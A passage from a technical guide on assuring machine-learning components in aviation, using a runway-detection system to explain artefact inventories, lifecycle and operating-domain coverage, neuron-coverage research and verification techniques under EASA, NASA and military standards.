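A project can also start from its budget and argue for the assurance level that fits. The temptation is strong because the cost of a higher level is immediate and obvious, while the benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. EASA's exclusions may add to the temptation, since an applicant who successfully argues that a failure is major instead of hazardous both reduces the workload and makes the application acceptable.

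Under MIL-STD-882E, a programme that leaves the tasks for index 1 incomplete must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then either pays for the work or prepares a formal case for accepting the high risk. For indices 2, 3 and 4, the recorded risk is serious, medium and low respectively. A representative of the system's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities acknowledge that budgets and schedules may influence which tasks a programme keeps, but warn that this will probably produce more risk. They want any such change explained, justified and approved.

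This safeguard depends on the index being right, because the index determines both the work required and the risk recorded if that work isn't finished. Suppose the runway finder should have index 1, but an overestimate of the pilot's role gives it index 3. The programme no longer has to analyse the design or the code. If it then skips some of the remaining tasks, it records a medium risk instead of a high one, and the users' representative doesn't have to agree.

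Reviewers can look for this by comparing dates. If a control category became more favourable after a cost estimate, they should ask what changed in the aircraft at the same time. A new independent sensor could justify the new category, but not just an added sentence about pilot vigilance. Reviewers should also check that the contract includes the required safety tasks, because developers have no contractual basis for doing tasks it omits, even when everyone agrees on the index.

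## Choosing which artefacts and lifecycle stages to examine

The assurance level sets how demanding the checks must be, but the team still has to decide what to check. It needs a full list of the system's artefacts to do this, because a claim to have examined 90% of them means little if nobody can identify the rest.

### Building the inventory

The list should include every artefact that could affect safety, even those the team doesn't plan to examine. Engineers can build it by starting with the software that will run on the aircraft and working backwards, asking what went into each item. The runway finder's inference model came from a trained model and a conversion tool. The trained model came from training code, settings, training images and perhaps a model bought from a supplier. The training images came from raw camera footage, a cleaning script and labelling rules. A list compiled from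 the project's document folder would probably omit the cleaning script, because nobody documented it.

EASA wants developers to be able to trace data from their origin, through every processing step, to their use in operation. If the data come from an external source, the developer may treat a later point as the origin but has to explain how the source was managed before that point. The inventory can therefore start with the supplier's delivery, as long as it has a row for that explanation.

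The team then links each artefact to a hazard or requirement that it could affect. This also tests the inventory, because a hazard with no linked artefacts suggests that the inventory is incomplete. If the team can't link an artefact to any hazard, either the artefact is irrelevant or the safety assessment may have overlooked something.

Next, the team marks what it will examine. NASA bases this choice on a criticality analysis, which ranks parts of the system by the impact and likelihood of a problem, and repeats the analysis as the project goes on. Finally, the team records a reason for each omission. Part of the runway finder's inventory might look like this:

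| Artefact | Linked hazard | Examined? | Reason if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling rules | Taxiway reported as runway | Yes | |
| Images removed during cleaning | Runway missed in low sun | Yes | |
| Inference model on the aircraft's computer | Position reported late | Yes | |
| Training software | Model differs from its recorded design | No | Team relies on tests of the finished model |
| Supplier's pretrained model | Wrong output on unusual images | No | Supplier will not release its training data |
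| Alert thresholds | No warning in fog outside the ODD | No | Check planned after flight trials |
| Labelling team's progress chart | None | Not relevant | No effect on the labels or the model |

Some of the reasons are better than others. A reviewer can assess the argument about the training software. The supplier's refusal explains why nobody examined the pretrained model, but it does not reduce the hazard. The check of the alert thresholds needs a date because it may otherwise never happen.

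NASA accepts that some of its objectives may not be applicable or feasible on a given project. An inventory has to distinguish these two cases, because an artefact that isn't applicable is removed from the relevant set, while one that can't feasibly be examined stays in it and counts as unexamined.

### Two measures of coverage

With an inventory in place, the team can calculate two figures:

Artefact coverage = relevant artefacts examined ÷ all relevant artefacts

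Lifecycle coverage = stages with at least one completed check ÷ all stages

Six of the seven artefacts in the table are relevant and the team has examined three, so artefact coverage is 50%. If the team had overlooked the training software, the pretrained model and the alert thresholds, it would have reported 100% for the same work. Because leaving relevant artefacts out of the inventory raises the percentage, a reviewer should check the inventory first.

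Lifecycle coverage has the same weakness, because it depends on which stages the team lists. The runway finder's lifecycle has eight stages, from requirements to operation. A team that has completed checks in the first seven has covered 88% of them, but it can report 100% if its list ends at integration. A stage also counts as covered once it has one approved document, so full coverage shows little more than that no listed stage was completely neglected.

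Artefact coverage also depends on how finely the team divides the material. Splitting one well-checked test report into ten chapters adds nine artefacts to the examined count. If 100,000 images count as a single artefact, someone who looks at 50 of them may claim to have examined it. The plan should state in advance what counts as an examination, including the size of any sample.

Reporting coverage separately for the artefacts linked to the worst hazards also helps, because a team could examine 95% of its artefacts and still leave out the test set. The team should give the counts and the inventory with any figures it reports.

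### What the published lists include

A team can check its inventory for gaps by comparing it with published lists. EASA's March 2024 concept paper is a good place to start for a machine-learning component. It runs from the concept of operations, which describes who will use the system and how, to implementation. It has ten numbered objectives on planning and requirements, eight on data, sixteen on learning and twelve on implementation, plus others on subjects such as security, human factors and model reuse.

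The list has separate objectives for testing the trained model and the inference model, so a team that works through it would notice if it had tested only the trained model. But the number of objectives met is a poor measure of coverage, because one objective covers eight aspects of the data, from its origin to the independence of the three data sets, while another requires only a description of the model's architecture.

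EASA leaves an objective to the developer's discretion, requires it, or requires the developer to satisfy it with independence, depending on the assurance level. Making a discretionary objective mandatory widens the scope of the work, but adding independence doesn't.

The list of objectives is also likely to change. In slides on its November 2025 proposal, EASA moved over-reliance on AI from the ethics objectives to human factors and left the objective on environmental impact unchanged. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules of each aviation field, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A team that links its inventory only to the objectives' numbers may have to redo the links.

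Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, start from the law instead of the lifecycle. They group the Act's obligations for high-risk systems into eleven requirements, divide these into 48 sub-requirements and attach 66 verification activities. Each activity is either a control, which concerns processes, documents and safeguards, or a test, which concerns the system's measured behaviour or properties. Each also has at least one of four targets. Counting the activities by their labels gives this grid:

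| | Data | Model | Processes | Final product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls (53) | 11 | 5 | 37 | 19 |
| Tests (13) | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

(The rows add up to more than 53 and 13 because some activities have several targets.)

The activities are spread unevenly across the grid. Four-fifths are controls, and more than half of all the activities are controls on processes. Some of these, such as a written quality policy, apply to the whole company and reveal little about any one system. Only four tests concern the model. Two cover explanations of its outputs, one covers fairness between groups of people, and one checks whether its confidence scores match its performance. Evidence on overall performance and robustness comes under the final product.

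Even an item labelled "test" may not require the assessor to run one. For stress testing, the assessor checks whether anyone has exposed the system to extreme loads. For red teaming, the assessor checks whether anyone has deliberately tried to make the system fail. An assessor could complete both checks by reading a report. The grid therefore measures scope. It can record that someone has examined robustness against attacks, but not whether the attacks were any good.

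Buscemi and colleagues chose four broad targets so that lawyers and regulators could follow them as easily as engineers. They don't present these targets as a full set of lifecycle stages, so the grid is unsuitable for calculating lifecycle coverage. For example, the trained runway finder and its converted version would both count as "model", so a team could fail to check the conversion and still fill every cell.

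The method was tried on an AI system that detects cyberattacks on the internal networks of vehicles made by Scania, the Swedish manufacturer. The results table mixes finished work with intentions. For example, the system had been tested with synthetic attacks, but the entry on fallback is an instruction to make sure that a fallback mode exists. Only the completed tests should count towards coverage. The table also has no entries for deliberate fault injection or for the whole requirement on societal and environmental well-being. Both omissions may be sensible for this system, but a reader can't tell because the table gives no reasons for them.

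### Fourteen tasks that measure scope

The fourteen US Navy "level of rigor" tasks that Green outlined come from a two-year project described by Nagy (2022) in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*. (A CDRL lists the documents that a defence contractor must deliver.) Nagy, who works at a weapons centre of the naval aviation command NAVAIR, derived the tasks from a mock development project in which two robots delivered packages and the training data had five classes and 17 attributes. That is a small basis for a general list, and the views are Nagy's own, not Navy policy.

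Nagy's (2022) slides of the same title assign the tasks to five levels. A task can recur at several stages, so the table gives the number of distinct tasks and the number of combinations of task and stage.

| Level | Stages with listed tasks | Different tasks | Task-stage combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | Requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code, testing | 14 | 32 |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture, algorithm design, testing | 14 | 26 |
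| 3 | Requirements, architecture, testing | 11 | 18 |
| 4 | Requirements, testing | 11 | 14 |
| 5 | Requirements | 4 | 4 |

(The heading for level 5 also names testing, but there are no testing tasks under it.)

Levels 1 and 2 have the same fourteen tasks, except that level 1 repeats six of them at the code stage. Levels 3 and 4 also share their tasks, but level 3 repeats four of them at the architecture stage. So the number of tasks measures scope. No level requires more thorough work on a given task than the level below it, and three of the tasks are "best practice discussions", which might take anywhere from an hour to a month.

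One of the tasks includes some grading of rigour. Engineers rank the attributes in the training data by importance, then work out how much of the data contains the most important ones. If the result falls in a green zone, the developer supplies evidence about the data and the success rates. In a yellow zone, the developer must also justify why the system can still handle unexpected inputs. In a red zone, the developer must add an account of how someone or something will supervise the algorithm in operation. The developer therefore has to provide more evidence when the data are weaker, regardless of the level.

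Two of Nagy's early tasks are worth adding to any inventory. The developer has to justify using AI instead of conventional code, and then justify how much autonomy the AI gets. The biggest gap in the five stages is that they stop at testing. A runway finder could have full coverage of all five without anyone checking how it performs in service.

For a component like the runway finder, EASA's list is the best of the three for finding missing artefacts. The EU AI Act grid is more useful afterwards, for noticing when a plan is mostly paperwork. None of the three replaces tracing the system's own history. EASA advises against treating the themes of its framework as separate checklists, and Agogino and colleagues warn that their list of evidence for neural networks in aircraft isn't comprehensive.

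### Artefacts that are easy to leave out

There is little evidence on which artefacts teams miss most often. The following six are easy to overlook because they disappear before the product is finished, belong to another company, or look like minor settings.

**Labelling instructions.** EASA expects the developer to create, refine and review the labelling rules, so there will be several versions. Suppose labellers had to include the runway's paved shoulders under the first version and exclude them under the second. If they labelled half the images before the change, the data set contains two definitions of a runway. The inventory should therefore list each version and the images labelled under it. When a contractor does the labelling, EASA leaves it to the developer to set the quality the contractor must achieve.

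Data cleaning can include deleting records with missing values and removing outliers. A script that deletes overexposed images may remove most of the approaches flown into a low sun, which the aircraft will still have to fly. Nobody can discover this by examining the images that remain. Agogino and colleagues emphasise tracing the training, validation and test sets back to the data as it was before the split. But in their lifecycle, cleaning comes before the split, so the team has to trace the data further back, to the raw footage. The team should keep the deleted images, or at least a count of them by reason and condition.

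Training tools include the training software, the computers it runs on and the method for setting the network's initial parameters. EASA wants developers to document the "credit" they seek from the training environment, meaning the claims that depend on it working correctly, and to qualify it accordingly. Developers have less to show about the tools if they test the finished model thoroughly and base no claims on the tools. A claim that someone else could reproduce the training depends on the tools much more.

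Developers often start from a model that someone else trained, possibly for a different purpose. EASA asks for an assessment of the impact of reusing it. For a commercial model, it also asks for an analysis of whether the model suits the requirements, and a plan to deactivate functions that the system doesn't use. A neural network may have no separate part to switch off, whereas an unused function in conventional software usually has its own code. The supplier's training data may also overlap with the developer's test set. If both include the same public photographs of airports, for example, the test score will be too high, and the developer may have no way of knowing.

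**The converted model on its target hardware.** Agogino and colleagues distinguish the model during training, the finished model, and the executable version that runs on the aircraft. Each version needs its own row, and so does the computer used for testing. EASA wants developers to identify how the test computer's hardware and software differ from the training computer's, and assess whether the differences could affect the model.

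**Monitoring thresholds.** EASA wants the system to monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits. It also wants the developer to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking in service that the design assumptions still hold. If a runway-detection system hands control back to the pilot when its confidence falls below 0.9, lowering the limit to 0.7 will produce fewer handovers but more wrong positions. This change may take only one line in a configuration file, but it can affect safety as much as retraining the model. The evaluation period also matters, because an annual review could leave a fault that appears with the first snow undetected for months.

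### Operation and change

Lifecycle coverage requires a completed check, so a plan to monitor a system in service doesn't cover the operation stage. For the runway finder, the first check in operation might compare three months of recorded approaches with the results predicted from the test set. NASA has eleven additional objectives for operation and maintenance, and several have little to do with code. For example, its analysts check whether operating procedures agree with the user documentation, whether training material prepares operators to use the system correctly, and whether the project team understands the anomalies that occur in service.

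Coverage figures apply to one version of a system. When someone proposes a change, NASA's analysts evaluate how it affects both completed and remaining checks. They look for hazards that the change could introduce or bring back, then repeat the affected tasks or add new ones. The inventory makes this easier because the team can follow links from the changed artefact to everything made from it.

| Change to the runway finder | Checks to repeat | Checks that usually still stand |
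|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the same data with new settings | Training records, and all tests of the trained, converted and integrated model | Requirements, ODD, labelling rules, data |
| New images or corrected labels in the training set | All of the above, plus the changed data and its separation from the test set | Requirements and ODD, if the conditions are the same |
| New conversion tool or aircraft computer | Comparison with the trained model, tests on the target, integration | Data and training |
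| New alert threshold | Tests of the monitor, crew procedures | Data and model |
| New use, such as steeper approaches | Hazards, assurance level, ODD, whether the data represent the new use, all tests that depend on these | Accuracy of the existing labels |

Retraining can alter every parameter in the network, so the team has to repeat much of its earlier checking. In conventional software, engineers can often concentrate on the changed module and whatever interacts with it. But a runway detector retrained to handle snow may get worse at dusk, even if the dusk images are unchanged. If the team had covered all eight lifecycle stages before retraining, only the first three (requirements, ODD, and data collection and labelling) still count for the new version. Its lifecycle coverage is 38% until the team repeats the other checks.

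A new use is harder to notice because no file changes. One solution is to give the intended use its own row in the inventory and link it to the hazards and the ODD. Then a proposal to fit the runway finder to a different aircraft changes that row, and the team has to follow the links.

Some changes happen without the team deciding to make them. Nagy gives the example of an undocumented change to a software interface, after which the model treats part of its input as missing. In the Scania case, new firmware elsewhere in the vehicle can alter the network traffic that the detector analyses, so Buscemi and colleagues recommend watching for such shifts and retraining or reviewing the model when they occur. Interfaces with other systems therefore belong in the inventory too, even when another team owns them.

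### Agreeing on changes in advance

Regulators also have to decide which changes need a new approval. EASA's concept paper leaves this open for aircraft, noting that AI-related changes to an approved design may need new classification criteria. If every retraining required a full new approval, developers would have a reason to leave a known fault in service.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the methods it will use to develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes using the agreed methods without a new submission.

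Such a plan mainly avoids repeating the regulator's review. The manufacturer still has to test every new version. A similar plan for the runway finder might allow retraining on new images from the same camera within the same ODD, and set pass marks for each type of weather. A new camera or a steeper approach would fall outside the plan and need another review by the regulator.

The plan should compare each new version with the one the regulator approved, as well as with the version before it. If the pass mark only requires each update to be no more than half a percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could all pass and leave the runway finder five points less accurate than the approved version.

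## Measuring coverage of the operating conditions

Artefact coverage shows which development products a team has examined, but not how much of the ODD its tests have reached. A written ODD is often just a list of conditions, which engineers must turn into countable items before they can calculate the percentage covered.

### From a list to a grid

Engineers start by choosing parameters. For the runway finder they might choose ten: the sun's height, its direction relative to the runway, visibility, rain, wetness of the runway, runway width, distance, approach angle, crosswind and image blur. They take the range of each parameter from the ODD and divide it into intervals. They might divide a visibility range of 800 metres to 10 kilometres into five intervals, narrower at the low end, where a small change alters the image more. One interval from each parameter defines a cell. EASA describes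 this as dividing the input space into "hyper-cubes" and counting the data points in each one.

Ten parameters with five intervals each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells. Some of these cannot occur, such as heavy rain on a dry runway. Ruling out that one combination removes 5⁸ = 390,625 cells, or 4% of the grid. The team can then calculate:

ODD coverage = possible cells containing at least one test ÷ all possible cells

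The team should remove a cell as impossible only if its conditions cannot occur, and should record the reason for each removal. Removing cells that are merely rare raises the coverage percentage, and rare conditions may be the dangerous ones.

The coverage percentage also depends heavily on the number of intervals per parameter, so it can't be interpreted without knowing how the grid was divided. A million test images could fill at most 10% of this grid. With three intervals per parameter, there would be only 59,049 cells, and the same images could fill all of them. With ten intervals, there would be 10 billion cells, and the images could fill at most 0.01%.

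Counting cells also treats common and rare conditions alike. EASA wants data to be both complete and representative, but these goals conflict because representative data are concentrated in the cells where aircraft usually fly, instead of spread across the whole grid as completeness requires. Also reporting the share of expected approaches that fall in covered cells helps, since a test set might fill 3% of the cells and still cover most approaches.

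EASA acknowledges that reliable information about these distributions is hard to get, and expects developers to judge completeness case by case, using several methods and a lot of expert work. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a two-year research project on approving machine learning, includes a grid to help developers choose among the methods.

### Covering pairs instead of cells

Almost no team can fill 9.8 million cells with real images. Combinatorial coverage requires only that, for any small group of parameters, every combination of intervals appears in at least one test, whatever the values of the other parameters. With groups of two, ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of intervals, so there are 45 × 25 = 1,125 combinations to cover. A single test covers 45 of them, one for each pair.

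| Target | Combinations to cover | Covered by one test | Fewest tests that could be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Pairs | 1,125 | 45 | 25 |
| Triples | 15,000 | 120 | 125 |
| Groups of four | 131,250 | 210 | 625 |
| All ten together | 9,765,625 | 1 | 9,765,625 |

(The last column is a lower limit. Tests usually overlap, so a real set has to be somewhat larger.)

Pairwise coverage exposes gaps in a data set that checking each parameter separately would miss. For example, it can reveal that no image combines a low sun with a wet runway, even if the data set has thousands of images of each.

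Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that needs three conditions. Suppose the runway finder fails only when a low sun, a wet runway and haze occur together, and the team has covered every pair with 45 tests. Each test contains 120 triples, so the 45 tests cover at most 5,400 of the 15,000 triples and may well miss this one. They also reach less than 0.001% of the cells. Covering every triple would catch this failure if the network always fails under those conditions, but could miss a failure that needs four.

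One test per combination is weak evidence. If the network misses 5% of runways in some combination, a single test will pass 95% of the time. The number of tests each combination needs is a statistical question, separate from coverage.

More data doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the result for a pair of conditions is an average over all the other conditions. If the team has 1,000 images with haze and a low sun, and the network gets 96% of them right, all 40 errors could still come from the 50 images in which the runway is also wet. The network would then be right on only 20% of those 50 images.

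### What EASA expects

EASA uses both kinds of target. Under objective DM-08, developers are to confirm that the ODD and the data sets are appropriate. For this, EASA expects the test set to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Under objective LM-16, developers are to confirm that they have finished verifying the trained model. For this, EASA expects performance results that cover "all pairs of ODD parameters" and checks of stability across the whole ODD. Under a later objective, EASA again expects coverage of all pairs once the model is part of the complete component.

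EASA doesn't say how finely to divide a parameter or what level of completeness is necessary. "Pairs of parameters" could mean all 1,125 pairs of intervals or just the 45 pairs of parameters. Under the second reading, a team could claim coverage with any results that vary both parameters in each pair. The first reading is more useful, and a team should state in its plan which one it uses. These objectives come from Issue 02, and the proposed Issue 03 may word them differently.

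### A method for filling every cell

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, April 2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), adopts the strictest reading of DM-08. It requires at least one test in every cell that remains after engineers have shrunk the grid.

Engineers first merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, provided this hides no difference that matters for safety. They then work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another. Where physics fixes the relationship, they can write an exact rule and exclude the combinations it makes impossible. If they know the relationship only from data, they can estimate how likely each combination is, but they need the regulator's agreement to exclude unlikely ones. Next they divide the parameters into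 intervals, using finer intervals for parameters that matter more to safety. A program then lists the combinations of intervals not yet covered, and engineers add test scenarios for them until none remain.

Stefani and colleagues tried this on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe an encounter:

| Variable | Range | Intervals at first | Intervals kept |
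|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | ±1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0–60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine possibilities | 9 | 1 |

The full grid has 55,296,000 cells. Reducing two variables to a single interval each cuts it to 192,000. Two rules about the aircraft's motion then remove more. One deletes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to meet in the time left. With τ seconds to go, the largest gap that still matters, in feet, is:

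h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200τ/60)

One rule limits the vertical separation to 100 feet, which counts as a near collision, plus the distance the aircraft can close at the maximum rate of 3,200 feet per minute. This limit is about 633 feet at 10 seconds, and from about 26 seconds it no longer excludes any of the range. The other rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together, the rules reduce the number of cells by 60%, to 76,416.

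The team then checked 1.97 million rows of data from its earlier simulations. The rows filled 6,455 of the original 192,000 cells (3.36%), but only 2,001 of the 76,416 that remained after the rules were applied (2.62%). Coverage fell because the rules deleted most of the filled cells. The simulations weren't designed to fill a grid, so the low figures shouldn't be used to judge VerticalCAS. The list of 74,415 empty cells is more useful because it shows engineers exactly what to simulate next.

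How far a developer can rely on the smaller grid depends on the assumptions used to remove cells. The paper's main result is the 60% reduction, but the earlier cut removed 99.7% of the cells and depends on stronger assumptions. The other aircraft's vertical speed got only one interval because that aircraft always flew level in these scenarios. Full coverage would therefore provide no evidence about encounters in which the other aircraft climbs or descends. The altitude rule also assumes level flight. If both aircraft could change height at the maximum rate, the gap would close twice as fast and the whole altitude range would matter from about 13 seconds, so many deleted cells would have to be restored.

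Stefani and colleagues dropped the previous advice from the grid because it doesn't describe the aircraft's positions. But VerticalCAS uses it to keep its advice consistent, so it can affect the next advice the pilot hears. Even if every filled cell contained all nine possible values of the previous advice, the data would cover only about 0.1% of the original grid.

The rule about aircraft moving apart is also doubtful. Two aircraft 300 feet apart and separating are in no danger unless the system wrongly directs the lower one to climb. Only a test in one of the deleted cells would reveal that mistake. Stefani and colleagues say the reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination, but that claim is harder to accept for this rule than for the altitude rule.

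The example also avoids the hardest part of the problem, because only three variables still had more than one interval when the team counted cells, and the team did not need to merge parameters or estimate dependencies from data. Stefani and colleagues call the example a proof of concept, and their main next step is to test the method on a larger ODD. The method does not cover purely categorical parameters, which have no natural order.

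They are also clear that a filled cell shows only that a test happened there. In older research on software testing, a test exposes a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Filling a cell helps with the first of these conditions. (A formal proof could cover every point inside a cell, while each test covers one.)

### Measuring coverage inside the network

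Other researchers have tried to measure how much of the network itself a test set exercises. A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, each of which produces a number in response to an input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage:

Neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test ÷ all neurons

Neuron coverage is appealing because one picture may run nearly all of a network's code, whereas activating all of its neurons is much harder. With the threshold at 0.75, a standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in three networks.

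Finer measures soon followed. *DeepGauge* (2018) divided the range of outputs each neuron produced during training into sections and counted how many sections the tests reached. It also counted outputs above or below that range, a measure called neuron boundary coverage. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) focused on the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions, and *NPC* (2022) measured coverage of paths through the network.

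Coverage matters for safety only if tests with higher coverage find more faults. Early evidence for this was encouraging but indirect. *DeepTest* (2017) found that neuron coverage in self-driving networks changed with the steering angle and differed between left and right turns, which suggests that coverage tracks the variety of situations in a test set.

Critics replied that something other than variety had been finding the faults. Researchers often generate test images by searching for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that this search probably explained the faults that earlier studies had credited to high coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020)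 tested the role of coverage more directly by generating test sets with higher neuron coverage. These sets exposed fewer defects, contained images that looked less natural and led the network to give a narrower range of answers.

*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared tests generated to raise coverage with tests generated by following the network's gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the error. The gradient method found more defects. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the comparison with a larger model and got the same result. It also found that retraining on the gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that the coverage-based tests had found. The two methods therefore seem to find different defects, which is a partial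 defence of coverage-based testing.

Defenders of coverage measures can also object that adversarial examples are the wrong way to judge them. In the *NPC* experiments, two of the older measures rose as test sets included more of the network's ordinary mistakes, but did not always rise with adversarial examples. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a test set made up entirely of extreme cases may find many faults while covering very little, just as one well-aimed test of conventional software can find a bug without running much of the program. They would rather judge coverage measures by real developer mistakes or by faults that researchers plant.

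Kim and colleagues nevertheless criticize NLC, a leading newer measure based on how much neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Adding tests can lower the NLC score. For example, if two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100, but adding tests that produce +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's designers responded by ignoring any test that lowers the score, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

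In the most recent large experiment, *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested language models by adding either adversarial examples or text with harmless random changes to sets of ordinary text. If coverage tracked errors, the adversarial examples should have raised it much more. On average they added only 0.32% more coverage than the randomly changed text did. In one group of models, for instance, neuron boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with adversarial examples and 21.6 with random changes. Nearly all of the increase came from adding new text, whether adversarial or not.

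The measures reflected variety better, scoring varied test sets above repetitive ones in 26 of 33 configurations and tracking the balance between categories in 30 of 33. Using neuron coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more adversarial examples (the paper gives both 3.35% and 4.56%).

A developer shouldn't offer high neuron coverage as evidence that a test set would find faults, but it may still be useful as a warning. If the team adds 10,000 images of supposedly new conditions and coverage barely moves, the images may be more alike than the team thought, although coverage already near its maximum would also barely move. The runway finder is an image network, so the older experiments are closer to it than Ren's are, but they give little reason to trust neuron coverage more.

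### How a full grid can mislead

The most serious failure is omitting a relevant parameter. Suppose every test image shows a dark asphalt runway, and the aircraft later flies to an airport with pale concrete runways. The test images could still fill every cell in the grid, because surface colour isn't one of its parameters. Adding colour as an eleventh parameter with two values would double the number of cells and reduce coverage from 100% to 50%.

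Any list of operating conditions can miss one that matters, since, as EASA notes, nobody can codify every possible background in an image. DM-08 also requires developers to reassess the ODD, and the test results can help with that. Images in the same cell should be about equally difficult, so if a cell contains 200 images from ten airports and all 12 errors come from one airport, something about that airport probably belongs in the ODD.

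Another approach is to let software find the parameters. Kim and colleagues describe a method in which a second network compresses each image into a few numerical features, and engineers then measure combinatorial coverage of those features. They report that this coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. The method can capture differences that people forgot to name, but the second network learns from the collected images. If none of them shows a concrete runway, it cannot learn that surface colour matters.

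Near-duplicate images can also inflate the count in a cell. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 5,400 images during a three-minute approach, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. If the plan requires 50 images per cell, two seconds of video could be enough. The VerticalCAS data were also highly repetitive, with 1.97 million rows averaging about 305 per filled cell. For the runway finder, the plan should set a minimum number of separate approaches, airports and days per cell, and treat frames from one approach as a single source.

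Near-duplicate frames can also end up in both the training and test sets. Neighbouring frames count as different data points, so a team that shuffles frames before dividing them can meet EASA's rule against shared data and still test the network on scenes almost identical to those it trained on. Keeping all frames from the same landing approach in one set avoids this, and keeping all frames from the same airport together is safer still.

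Neuron coverage may not show that a test set is repetitive. Ren and colleagues built repetitive test sets by making small changes to a small sample of texts. On the language model Llama 2, with the threshold at 0.5, the original texts reached 60.3% neuron coverage and a repetitive set of the same size reached 58.6%. The gap was much larger for neuron boundary coverage, which was 45.0% for the original texts and 26.3% for the repetitive set. Test sets made from altered copies also vary in how repetitive they are. Kim and colleagues measured variety by the pattern of neurons' outputs and found that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images kept most of the variety of a full test set of 10,000. Much more variety was lost when all 100 images came from a single cluster of similar ones.

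Simulated data also complicate coverage measurement, because a simulator can fill any cell. A team with real images in only 20% of a grid's cells could generate the rest and report 100% coverage. EASA says that test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate a more detailed model and may be tested entirely on data from a high-fidelity model.

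*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), a paper on US defence testing, argues for combining evidence from tests of different fidelity, meaning how accurately they reproduce the system and its surroundings. It also warns that performance in a test environment may not match performance in the field. A single coverage figure hides this difference, so the team should report real and simulated data separately:

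| Pairs of values covered (invented figures) | Number | Share of 1,125 |
|---|---|---|
| By real images | 810 | 72% |
| By simulated images only | 270 | 24% |
| By neither | 45 | 4% |

The team can check the simulator on pairs that have both real and simulated images. If the runway finder misses 1% of runways in simulated haze but 6% in real haze, the team has reason to distrust its results for the 270 pairs it has only simulated. Close agreement is more reassuring, but it is weakest as evidence for the conditions that are hardest to photograph, such as heavy snow at night, because the team has no real images of them to compare.

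## Choosing techniques, independence and documentation

Coverage figures show which artefacts and conditions a team has checked, but not how rigorously. Rigour consists of four choices that the plan must also specify for each artefact: the technique, the pass criterion, who does the checking, and what they record. A team can handle one of these well and another badly, for instance by running an excellent test but recording only the score.

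### Techniques, from review to proof

The usual techniques form a rough ladder.

| Technique | Example for the runway finder | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Informal review | An engineer reads the labelling rules and comments on them | A knowledgeable person noticed nothing wrong |
| Structured review | Two people compare every rule with the requirements and log each finding | They found no fault of the kinds they looked for |
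| Requirements-based testing | For each requirement, the team runs cases with a known right answer | The model met the requirement in those cases |
| Adversarial testing | A program searches for small image changes that push the marked region onto a taxiway | This search found no failure within its budget |
| Formal proof | Engineers prove that, for a given image, no brightness change of up to 2% moves the region by more than ten pixels | The property holds for every input in the stated range |

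Higher techniques don't replace lower ones. A reviewer might notice that nobody wrote a requirement for closed runways, which airports mark with a large painted cross. Tests derived from the requirements won't cover closed runways, and neither will a proof that the system meets those requirements.

A single failure in adversarial testing shows that the system can fail, but the strength of a pass as evidence depends on how thorough the search was. An engineer who tries 200 changes to the input by hand and a program that tries two million may both report "no failure found", so the record has to include the method, the limits on the changes and the number of attempts.

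### Pass criteria

A team should fix the pass criterion before it sees the results, and have a sound reason for choosing it. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) built a system that recognises airport signs in images from a camera on the aircraft. It could warn the crew or brake if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission. Two neural networks detect signs, and a monitor blocks the output unless both identify the same sign in nearly the same place.

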